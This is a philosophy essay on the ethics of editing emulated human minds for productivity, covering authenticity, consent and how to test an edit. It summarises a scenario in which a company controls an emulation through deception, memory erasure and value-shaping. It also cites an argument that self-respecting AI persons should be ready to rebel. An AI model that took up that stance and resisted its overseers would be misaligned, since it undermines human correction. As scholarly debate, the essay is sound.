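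An unfitting feeling can still be good to have. A driver who finds a traffic jam hilarious has a better morning than one who is annoyed, even though annoyance is the more fitting response. Unfitting happiness matters most when it stops someone from changing what is wrong. Elliott's accountant could sell the house or find another job, and his unease might prompt him to do so. An emulated accountant whose owner won't let her leave gains nothing from being miserable, even if her misery is fitting. The better objection in her case is that her owner could have let her leave but edited her instead.

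Comparing the edited copy with an unedited original who works the same hours could help show what the edit changed. If the original is furious about losing her evenings and the copy isn't, somebody should ask why. The original's reaction isn't necessarily right, since she may be depressed or unusually irritable, but she would give reasons that others could check.

### Which of them is her true self?

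A patient Kramer called Tess told him after she stopped taking Prozac that she wasn't herself. Yet she was now as she had been for most of her life before the drug. If each of us has a true self that we discover, then Prozac had either revealed hers or hidden it, and she might be wrong about which.

In *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000), the philosopher David DeGrazia argues that people partly create themselves through their choices. He discusses a woman who isn't ill but wants Prozac to make her more outgoing and confident. In his view, if she understands what she is doing and decides for herself, the new personality is authentically hers, even though the drug worked faster than years of effort would have.

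DeGrazia's reply supports the view that an emulated accountant who asks an engineer to make her less anxious is acting authentically, because she is creating herself. The reply doesn't justify edits her owner makes on his own initiative, because those aren't acts of self-creation.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, combine the two approaches. They distinguish a person's traits from her values, and consider how well a change fits what she has valued over time. By this standard, an accountant who had wished for years to be calmer could become calm overnight and still be herself. She would have a weaker claim to still be herself if she had always put her sister before her job and the edit suddenly reversed that priority. They also warn that talk of authenticity can disguise paternalism, as when a doctor overrules a patient by deciding that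 her real self would have agreed with him.

Experiments give a further reason for caution. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that people were more likely to say a behaviour reflected someone's true self when they thought it was morally good. As a result, people with different moral values disagreed about which behaviour reflected the person's true self.

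The accountant's owner might therefore say that the edit had brought out her true, hard-working self, while her sister might say it had buried her true, affectionate self. Each could be describing what they liked about her. The experiments show how people use the idea of a true self, but they don't show that no such thing exists. Most of the behaviour they tested was also plainly moral or immoral, and a love of invoices is neither. Still, they do mean that someone's strong feeling that the edited accountant isn't really herself is poor evidence against the edit until we know what else that person dislikes about it.

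Emulations also make it harder to say that anyone has lost her true self. If an engineer edits the only running emulation of an accountant, her old personality is gone unless somebody restores it. If he copies her first and edits only the copy, the original keeps working with her personality unchanged, and her sister still has the person she knew. But the copy may object that the original is somebody else, whose survival doesn't make up for the loss of the copy's own personality.

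### Willing servants

Writers have discussed the objection that the edit serves somebody else's ends, but mostly in relation to artificial people whom engineers would design from scratch to enjoy serving us. Petersen defends making them. In his view, a robot that longs to fold laundry isn't a slave, because it isn't working against its will. He adds that its makers would have to let it go if it ever reasoned its way out of this desire, and that people ought to give it unnecessary laundry to fold if they stopped wearing clothes.

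In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen answers the charge that a robot designed to serve would lack autonomy. He imagines that in the distant future, evolution has produced people whose greatest pleasure is helping others. We wouldn't call them less free than we are. He then imagines that a machine builds an exact duplicate of one of them today. If the evolved person is free and her duplicate is not, then freedom depends on where someone came from, even when the two are identical in every detail, which Petersen finds hard to believe.

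Bales thinks freedom depends partly on origins. He borrows the philosopher Alfred Mele's case of two academics. Ann works extremely hard because of the values she has developed. Beth is more relaxed and doing well in her own way, until her dean has her hypnotised into having Ann's values. The two women are now much alike, but only Ann seems to be running her own life. Bales treats this as a reason to accept theories on which a person's history matters, though he acknowledges that they are controversial.

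Bales has two complaints about willing servants. The first is that a servant who vacuums only because somebody else wants a clean room has no aims of her own, which he thinks shows a lack of self-respect. He compares her to a wife, described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see. The second is that the servant's makers gave her these desires because they wanted a servant. Only the second complaint applies to an accountant who loves auditing for its own sake and would do it for anyone.

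Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, also emphasise self-respect. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers gave it a deep desire to dive into the Sun and send back data. It knows why it has this desire, happily endorses it, and will feel intense pleasure as it dissolves. They think an artificial person with the moral status of a human should have the freedom to explore values other than those its makers chose. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, goes further, arguing that a self-respecting person should be ready to rebel against severe oppression. An owner who edits an emulated mind for diligence is unlikely to want it to be ready to rebel.

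In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski (2023) thinks that building willing servants may well be immoral, partly because it is manipulative, but that the law should usually permit it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile. Even if he is right about the law for servants designed from scratch, his argument doesn't extend to editing someone who already has values, because it relies on there being no earlier desires for the designer to override.

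Petersen limits his own defence in the same way. He calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person servile desires that she would have rejected, and his critics agree. An emulation of a human already has many desires before anyone edits her, so an owner who wants to make the accountant servile against her will cannot justify this with Petersen's argument, the best-known defence of willing servants.

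An owner can't excuse an edit by saying that he changes only a saved file and that nobody exists until he runs it, any more than a surgeon who rearranged a patient's values under anaesthetic could excuse himself by saying that nobody was awake. The file already contains somebody's memories, plans and attachments, whereas a robot's designer starts without any. The original may wake up unharmed elsewhere, as the surgeon's patient does not, which makes the edit less like a theft from the original. But the person who wakes up with the new desires is still someone whose old desires the owner overrode.

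### The case of Emma

Bradley and Saad use a story set in 2080 to show how far an owner might go in editing an emulation. In one part of it, a company called OpenMind rolls back an emulation named Emma so that she thinks she has just returned from holiday. OpenMind wants her to be productive, but also wants to be sure she will never act against human interests.

Once Emma can think coherently, OpenMind puts her in virtual situations that reveal what she wants when her interests conflict with those of humans. It often lets her believe that she has escaped into the real world and can copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she makes a choice that the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It erases her memory regularly even when she behaves well, in case she is forming a plan.

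Rolling her back saves the company the cost of running her while she sleeps. It also keeps her from aging mentally, which would sharply reduce her performance after about a hundred subjective years. For research, OpenMind makes copies that exist just long enough to solve one part of a problem and report the answer.

A largely automated process then shapes her values. It makes her feel stress, anxiety or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. It also tries many versions of her life history to find one that gives her deeply held values that feel authentic to her. The company tests these values by subjecting her to exclusion, betrayal and bereavement, and adjusts her until they mostly survive. As a further precaution, it gives her a strong aversion to thinking about her own values. After about ten million subjective years of this, customers can hire her for limited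 tasks. Her copies go through another ten billion years of tests before general release, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

Emma's case is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that values are authentic if they feel authentic, or if their owner endorses them on reflection. OpenMind deliberately made her values feel authentic and discouraged her from reflecting on them, so her sincerity is evidence only that the process worked.

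Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. Three of them apply especially well to productivity edits:

- **Brainwashing.** When Emma begins to believe that humans shouldn't dominate artificial minds, the company deletes the belief. It gives her no argument against it, and bypasses the ways in which she would normally change her mind.
- **Stunting.** OpenMind holds back many of her abilities, including her ability to change her values, for reasons that have nothing to do with her own good. It does improve her memory and speed, but it chooses which abilities to improve according to what makes her safe and useful. An accountant could likewise become faster at invoices and less able to imagine another career.
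- **Exploitation.** Nobody pays Emma. She may say that she loves filing taxes, but the company controls her completely and helped to create that attitude. Paying her would be an improvement, but she still couldn't look for other work and might not be able to use the money.

The other wrongs are creating her for such a life, destroying many of her copies, making her suffer, deceiving her, watching her constantly, confining her, and giving her no say in the rules she lives under.

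OpenMind might offer Emma a great deal of pleasure to make up for all this. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's reply that he couldn't justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. Pleasure for a later Emma also can't compensate an earlier Emma whom the company deleted.

The story is extreme, and Bradley and Saad don't present it as typical. Much of what OpenMind does comes from its fear that Emma is dangerous. An owner who reduced an emulated accountant's boredom once, and told her, wouldn't need to fake her escape or erase her memory. But he could still be guilty of brainwashing her even if he never deceived her or caused her pain, so a gentler process wouldn't answer every objection.

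### Is it different from upbringing?

Parents, schools and employers also shape what people want. A trainee auditor may start out indifferent to accounts and come to care deeply about small errors in them. Petersen argues that if it is acceptable for parents to encourage a child to love mathematics, it is odd to condemn someone for creating a person who loves it from the start.

Chomanski compares several ways a professor might get a talented student to become a philosopher. In one, he gives her one-sided career advice that leaves out his former students who are happy in law or business. In another, he slips a mind-control pill into her water. In a third, he meets her as a new student with no idea what she wants to do, and gradually instils a love of philosophy in her before giving the same one-sided advice. The professor acts wrongly each time, but Chomanski thinks the pill is much worse,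 because it overrides her existing ability to make decisions rather than exploiting a weakness in it or filling a gap.

An edit that makes the accountant love auditing is like the pill in this respect, because it works whether or not there is anything to love about auditing. Ordinary training can fail because it has to work through her experience and judgement. If she finds auditing pointless, she may tell her trainer so and leave.

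Bales points to two other differences. People can usually give up many of the desires they grew up with, while a servant who wants only to serve has no other desire that could lead her to change. He also thinks that choosing someone's goals needn't undermine her autonomy if her maker has her flourishing in mind and leaves her considerable freedom to decide how to pursue it, roughly as good parents do. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that the creators of an artificial mind would have obligations to it like a parent's to a child, and greater than those they owe to strangers.

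None of these differences separates all edits from all upbringings. A father who raises his daughter only to run the family firm, and hides every alternative from her, is more like the accountant's owner than like a good parent. An engineer who helps the accountant become calmer, at her request, is like a therapist. The method matters less than whether the person had a chance to resist the change, whom it was meant to benefit, and whether she can undo it. An owner who secretly edits a worker for profit acts for his own benefit and leaves her little chance to resist or undo the change, which is more control than most parents have ever had.

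### Whose consent counts?

An owner could try to answer the objection by getting permission. With emulations, he first has to decide whom to ask.

The best time to ask the accountant for consent is before anyone copies her, because there is only one person to ask, and the original and any copies will all remember having agreed. But she may picture herself as the one who stays unedited. If the owner plans to keep one original and make 99 edited copies, 99 of the 100 people who live with her decision will be edited, and she may have given them little thought.

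Once a person has been copied, she can no longer consent to edits on the copy's behalf. The two have separate futures, like twins, and one twin can't consent to brain surgery on the other. The original could still be a useful advocate, because she knows better than anyone else what the copy cared about just before the edit.

The owner could instead start the copy, explain the edit and ask for her consent. Her agreement would matter if she understood the edit and could safely refuse. But an owner who can delete and restart her can keep asking until he gets the answer he wants. If he asks each copy at a slightly different moment, and each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one of 20 copies agrees is about 88%. He could also do what OpenMind does for bureaucratic work and always ask her when she thinks she has just come back from holiday.

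Asking Emma for consent only after the edit is worse. Bradley and Saad point out that she can't have agreed in advance to the process that produces her agreement. They add that her consent couldn't be informed, because OpenMind has to deceive her. Her mind also changes so much, they argue, that agreeing at one stage doesn't mean she still agrees at the next. They think we should demand stronger evidence of consent when a procedure mainly benefits somebody else, as we do when a person offers a kidney to a stranger.

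Still, asking an edited worker is better than not asking. Suppose half of all edits are good for the worker, and that 99% of workers approve of a good edit afterwards, while 95% approve of a bad one. If the accountant approves, the chance that her edit was good rises only from 50% to 51%. If she objects, it falls to 17%. An owner who took consent seriously would therefore give her approval almost no weight and treat her objection as a reason to stop. Someone else would also need to make sure that he did. Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that protecting vulnerable emulations is mainly a matter of designing good institutions, and that several competing ones are more likely to succeed than a single central authority.

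## Could edited workers judge what they had lost?

The accountant is the obvious person to ask about an edit, since she has lived with and without it. In *On Higher and Lower Pleasures*, Mill trusted people like her to judge which of two pleasures is worth more, provided all or almost all of them agreed.

But his judges must be able to enjoy both pleasures, and an edit can take away this ability while leaving the memory. Suppose an engineer has removed the accountant's attachment to her sister. She remembers their Sunday lunches in detail and remembers laughing, but she can no longer feel why she looked forward to them.

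Mill noticed something similar in people who lose their intellectual tastes because they have no time for them. He thought they settled for lesser pleasures because they couldn't get or enjoy any others, not out of considered preference. He would presumably give little weight to the edited accountant's opinion of Sunday lunch. But her unedited original can't judge properly either, because she has never felt what the edited accountant feels about invoices.

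Relying on a majority view is also unwise when people are easy to copy. If an owner makes a thousand copies of the edited accountant, almost everyone who has lived both ways may prefer the edited life, but the copies are all repeating one woman's opinion.

### Noticing a loss and minding it

Suppose the accountant used to phone her sister every Sunday but hasn't called for four months. She may not have noticed, in which case someone can show her the call log. If she sees the log and doesn't care, more information won't help. Or the log may upset her, but she still doesn't call, because whenever she reaches for the phone she sees an unopened invoice and starts work, or because her owner has blocked the number. An owner who waits for complaints will probably hear only from an accountant who is upset.

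If an edited worker doesn't care about what was removed, that doesn't prove she has lost anything worth having. People's values also change without editing. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) gives the example of someone who valued a life of action when young and now prefers intellectual pursuits. We wouldn't conclude that he must be wrong just because he doesn't miss the action.

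Some evidence suggests that people can fail to notice changes in their own minds. Purto, Anabalon and colleagues (2024), in *Self-perceptual blindness to mental fatigue in mining workers*, analysed about 496,000 tests of 12,645 Chilean mine workers. Before a shift, the workers rated how they felt from 1 ("Full of energy") to 7 ("Completely exhausted"), then pressed a button each time a black circle appeared on a screen. Their ratings were almost uncorrelated with their test scores (−0.03). In 93% of the 45,172 tests classified as showing fatigue, the worker had not reported feeling tired.

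The researchers suggest that fatigue impairs the parts of the brain that would detect it, and compare this to a drunk driver who says he is fit to drive. An edit could cause a similar problem if it changed the circuits the accountant would use to notice the change.

But the miners may have known they were tired. They took the test just before work and could have lost a shift by admitting to fatigue. The analysis also pooled everyone's results, so a rested man with naturally slow reactions could look tired. It is unclear why only 9% of the tests ended up in the fatigued groups. Purto and colleagues say that scores up to 40 out of 100 counted as fatigue, and with an average score of about 44, that should have included roughly two-fifths of the tests. The researchers' affiliations include AlertPlus, the company behind the testing system.

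The study is therefore better evidence that employers shouldn't rely on what workers say about their fatigue than that workers can't feel it. An emulated worker whose owner can delete her has an even stronger reason to say she is fine.

Apathy raises the same problem. Doctors who assess it in people with dementia often ask a relative as well as the patient, and relatives tend to report more apathy than patients do. Some patients may not realise how much they have changed, or may not care. But the gap between the two ratings doesn't show who is right. A worn-out relative may exaggerate, and can't tell whether someone sitting quietly is enjoying her own thoughts. The accountant's sister would be useful because she might notice changes that the accountant missed or didn't care about, but she could make the same mistakes as a patient's relative.

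### Choosing a life you can't imagine

If the accountant can't judge the edit well afterwards, perhaps she should decide beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that some choices are too unfamiliar to judge well in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and also change what they care about most. Paul's main example is having a first child, and she introduces the idea by imagining a choice to become a vampire.

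In standard decision theory, people should evaluate a choice by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. But someone who doesn't know what an outcome will be like can't put a reliable value on it. Even if she could, she might value it differently once she experienced it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. One uses the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but can't describe it, and it seems reasonable to look without knowing what the experience is like. Another reply is that some people considering a gender transition are so depressed that not transitioning would clearly be terrible, so they can choose to transition without knowing exactly how it will feel. An exhausted accountant facing decades of fourteen-hour days could choose an edit for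 a similar reason.

The mystery box analogy helps her less if the edit itself makes people enthusiastic, because a box that hypnotised everyone into praising it would get the same reviews as a good one.

Emulation does remove one difficulty with other people's reports, which is that the people reporting may differ from the person deciding. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who refuse an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she belongs to can't conclude that her own chance is 50%. The accountant, unlike a prospective parent, can avoid this problem by asking an edited copy of herself, who had the same history until the edit.

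Paul would still object that the accountant has to decide for herself what the edited life is worth to her. The edited copy can report that she loves invoices and rarely thinks about her sister, but she and the original accountant would judge this change differently.

### Being glad afterwards

An owner might answer that the accountant will be glad of the edit once it's done. People often reason this way, and it often works. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) begins with an evening when Harman chose to work on her paper instead of going to a film, because she knew she would be glad the next day.

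She then considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking about having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and be glad that she didn't wait. That doesn't mean she should have a baby at fourteen. But her later gladness wouldn't be confused, because it is reasonable for a mother to be glad that her child exists.

Harman explains that what we can reasonably prefer can change with whom we love and who we have become. The mother has a reason to prefer the past as it was, because she loves a particular child. The girl has no child to love yet, so she doesn't have that reason. Even if she is certain that she will have it one day, that doesn't give it to her now.

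Beliefs seem to work differently from preferences. If the accountant knows that better evidence will convince her tomorrow that a supplier is dishonest, she should believe it today. The goal of belief is always truth, which doesn't change overnight. In Harman's view, preferences have no such fixed goal.

The edited accountant's approval can be sincere and reasonable without justifying the edit. She may like the person she has become, have projects she cares about and not want the edit reversed. An owner who admits that he shouldn't have edited her can't conclude from this that he should now change her back, because her attachment to her present life gives her a new reason to refuse.

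Her approval may count for even less. Harman excludes cases in which the later gladness is unreasonable, such as when a drug makes someone choose terribly and feel delighted with every choice. An edit that made the accountant crave invoices and approve of the craving would be much like this drug.

### Outsiders get it wrong too

Even if edited workers can't reliably judge what they have lost, it doesn't follow that unedited people should decide for them. People with serious disabilities often rate their lives much more highly than other people expect, which researchers call the disability paradox. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that being disabled isn't in itself bad for a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has also pointed out that society readily offers disabled people the role of "brave inspiration" but not that of someone thriving in an unusual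 body.

Outsiders make such mistakes partly because they imagine too little. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly notes that most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. People also overestimate how well they can imagine other lives, so they ignore what the people living those lives say. An unedited person who pictures the accountant's evenings without friends will probably picture herself being lonely, but the accountant may not be lonely.

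Philosophers disagree about how widely this applies. Harman discusses deaf adults who are glad that no one cured them as babies. She thinks their preference is reasonable, but she also thinks hearing would have been better for them, a claim she admits is controversial. On Barnes's view, Harman's mistake would be to assume that a life is worse because it is different.

The comparison between disabled people and edited workers has limits, because nobody redesigned disabled people's standards for profit. Disabled people also complain about things that are bad for them, such as buildings they can't enter, so they aren't satisfied with everything. The accountant's good opinion of her life would deserve more trust if it fell when her owner treated her badly.

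*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check whether critics of a change simply prefer what they are used to. It describes an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a bar of chocolate. When offered a swap, around 90% kept what they had. The students may just have quickly grown fond of their gifts, but many other experiments also point to status quo bias.

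Their test applies when someone thinks it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction. If they think a change in the other direction would also be bad, they should explain why the present amount is the best one. For example, someone who objects to making the accountant slightly less prone to boredom should say whether she ought to be slightly more prone to it. If she shouldn't, her present level would have to be exactly right, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

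Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons why it might be best to keep the current amount of a trait. Evolution may have set the amount correctly, although it did so for producing descendants on the savanna, not for happiness. Changing the amount may be expensive, or it may be too risky. The change may also benefit nobody who already exists, because it replaces the person instead of improving her life. Saved copies make the expense and risk easier to manage, but they don't resolve the worry about replacement.

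In a second version of the test, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's intelligence, and that people take a permanent gene therapy to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears, so they are about to become cleverer than they were at the start. It would be absurd to put the poison back to prevent this.

Suppose a computer fault makes the accountant more easily bored, and engineers cancel it out with an edit. When they later fix the fault, the edit remains, so she is less easily bored than she was originally. Few people would want to bring the fault back, which suggests that a small reduction in boredom isn't so bad. But suppose the fault had made her cling to her sister, and the edit had weakened that attachment. Fixing the fault would then leave her still fond of her sister, but less so than she was originally. Many people would want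 to restore what she had lost, so the test doesn't favour every edit.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the reversal test gives a less definite answer for very large changes than for small ones, because a wide range of settings is more likely to contain the best setting. A critic can therefore accept a small reduction in boredom and still oppose deleting the capacity for it.

### Eight against three

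Suppose an engineer makes two copies of the accountant and edits one of them. After a year, each rates both lives out of 10.

| Who is judging | Unedited life | Edited life |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy | 8 | 3 |
| Edited copy | 3 | 8 |

Edited and unedited workers could each prefer their own life even if neither life was better. In a survey that Bostrom and Ord cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had a reliable service, 60.2% preferred the combination they had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable one that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

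A vote between the two copies is a tie. If the owner makes 98 more copies of the edited accountant, the edited life wins by 99 votes to 1, and its average rating becomes 7.95 against 3.05 for the unedited life. If he copies the unedited accountant instead, the figures reverse, so the result depends only on which accountant he copied more often.

Perhaps some ratings shouldn't count. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers a man who will want to be single if he marries and will want to be married if he stays single. Bykvist argues that prudence should consider only how a person feels about a life while he is leading it. This is sensible advice for the man, since he will be dissatisfied either way and can ask which life would dissatisfy him less. But if we ignore the accountants' ratings of each other's lives, the only ratings left are those they give their own lives, and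 both are 8.

Bykvist also warns in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that a theory can become incoherent if it holds both that our desires determine what is good for us and that our preferences determine what is better for us. The two accountants show how this might happen. Their lives satisfy their desires equally well, so the lives seem equally good. But each life is better than the other according to the preferences of the woman living it.

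The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In the simplest version, let *w* be the weight of the unedited accountant's opinion and 1 − *w* the weight of the edited one's. Then:

unedited life = 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*

edited life = 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 5*w*

The unedited life scores higher only if *w* is more than a half. Suppose a single accountant runs for ten years before an edit and ninety years after it. If we weight her opinions by time, *w* is 0.1, and the edited life scores 7.5 against 3.5 for the unedited one. But her owner decides how long she runs, so he could make almost any edited life score higher by leaving the edit in place for long enough.

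According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats our future selves as other people. She also doubts that we can compare ratings across such large changes. If the edit has dulled all the accountant's feelings, she may rate her life an 8 only because it is nearly as good as she can now imagine. Pettigrew suggests ways to match one self's scale to another's, but philosophers haven't agreed on one.

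Someone could instead give the earlier self a veto. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. The accountant might say the same to her sister about the edit. But early ideals may be foolish, and a permanent veto would also stop people from outgrowing them.

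### Tests that only emulations allow

An engineer could get closer to Mill's ideal judge with reversible edits. Suppose the accountant spends a month unedited and then a month edited. The engineer saves her and starts two copies, leaving the edit in place in one and reversing it in the other. Both remember the same two months. If they disagree about which month was better, the cause is probably the state each is in while judging.

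A second pair should live through the edited month first, in case people prefer whichever month is more recent. If all four copies choose the same month, that would be much better evidence than a single worker's approval.

Whether the edited and restored copies agree about an edit should depend on what it changed. If it lifted a depression, the restored copy might beg to have the edit back, and both copies would agree that the edited month was better. If it increased her desire to work, the edited copy might be eager to continue, while the restored one might wonder why she had missed so many dinners. If it removed attachment, the edited copy might be indifferent, while the restored one might call her sister in tears.

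When the two copies disagree about attachment, the restored copy is the better judge by Mill's standard. She may still be able to enjoy both a good day's work and her sister's company, while the edited copy can enjoy only the work. An edit that adds a new pleasure could make the edited copy the better judge instead. But if each copy can enjoy something that the other can't, neither meets Mill's standard.

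Reversing an edit also may not restore the old mind, because the wanting system, for example, can stay sensitized. A copy saved before the edit wouldn't have this problem, but it would know nothing of the month the worker spent edited. The engineer could ask both the restored worker, who remembers that month, and the copy, whose mind he can be sure nobody has altered.

Each of the four judges is also a person, and may want to go on living in the state she prefers. Stopping them all when the test ends could go against the very interests the test is meant to identify.

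### Checking more than opinions

Other measurements could help when the copies disagree. An engineer could compare activity in the brain's circuits for liking while each copy works, rests and has lunch with her sister. If this activity tracked enjoyment reliably, it could show whether one copy's 8 reflected more enjoyment than the other's. For a hedonist, that would largely settle their disagreement. Nobody yet has such a measure for human enjoyment in general.

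He could also test for lost abilities by checking whether the edited copy can still tell from her sister's voice that something is wrong, or whether a song she once loved still moves her. The tests wouldn't measure how much these abilities are worth, but she has to know about a loss before she can weigh it.

Her choices after a reversal would also be useful. The restored copy could live normally for a few weeks, away from the invoices, and then decide whether to have the edit again. If she keeps refusing after she has had time to remember the edited month's pleasures as well as its drawbacks, her owner should take that seriously. But she may turn down a good edit because she is used to being herself again, just as the students kept their mugs.

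An owner could bias any of these tests without lying. Suppose he edits 100 copies, each at a slightly different setting, and 20 are enthusiastic about the edit. If he deletes the other 80 and makes four more copies of each of the 20, an inspector who questions all 100 workers will find that every one approves, although only 20% of the copies he first edited did.

An owner might mislead an inspector without meaning to. If he keeps adjusting settings until the copies stop complaining, some of his edits will make them happier and others will only stop the complaints. The inspector would need a record of every copy the owner started, including those he deleted, and the right to restart some of the deleted copies and question them as well.
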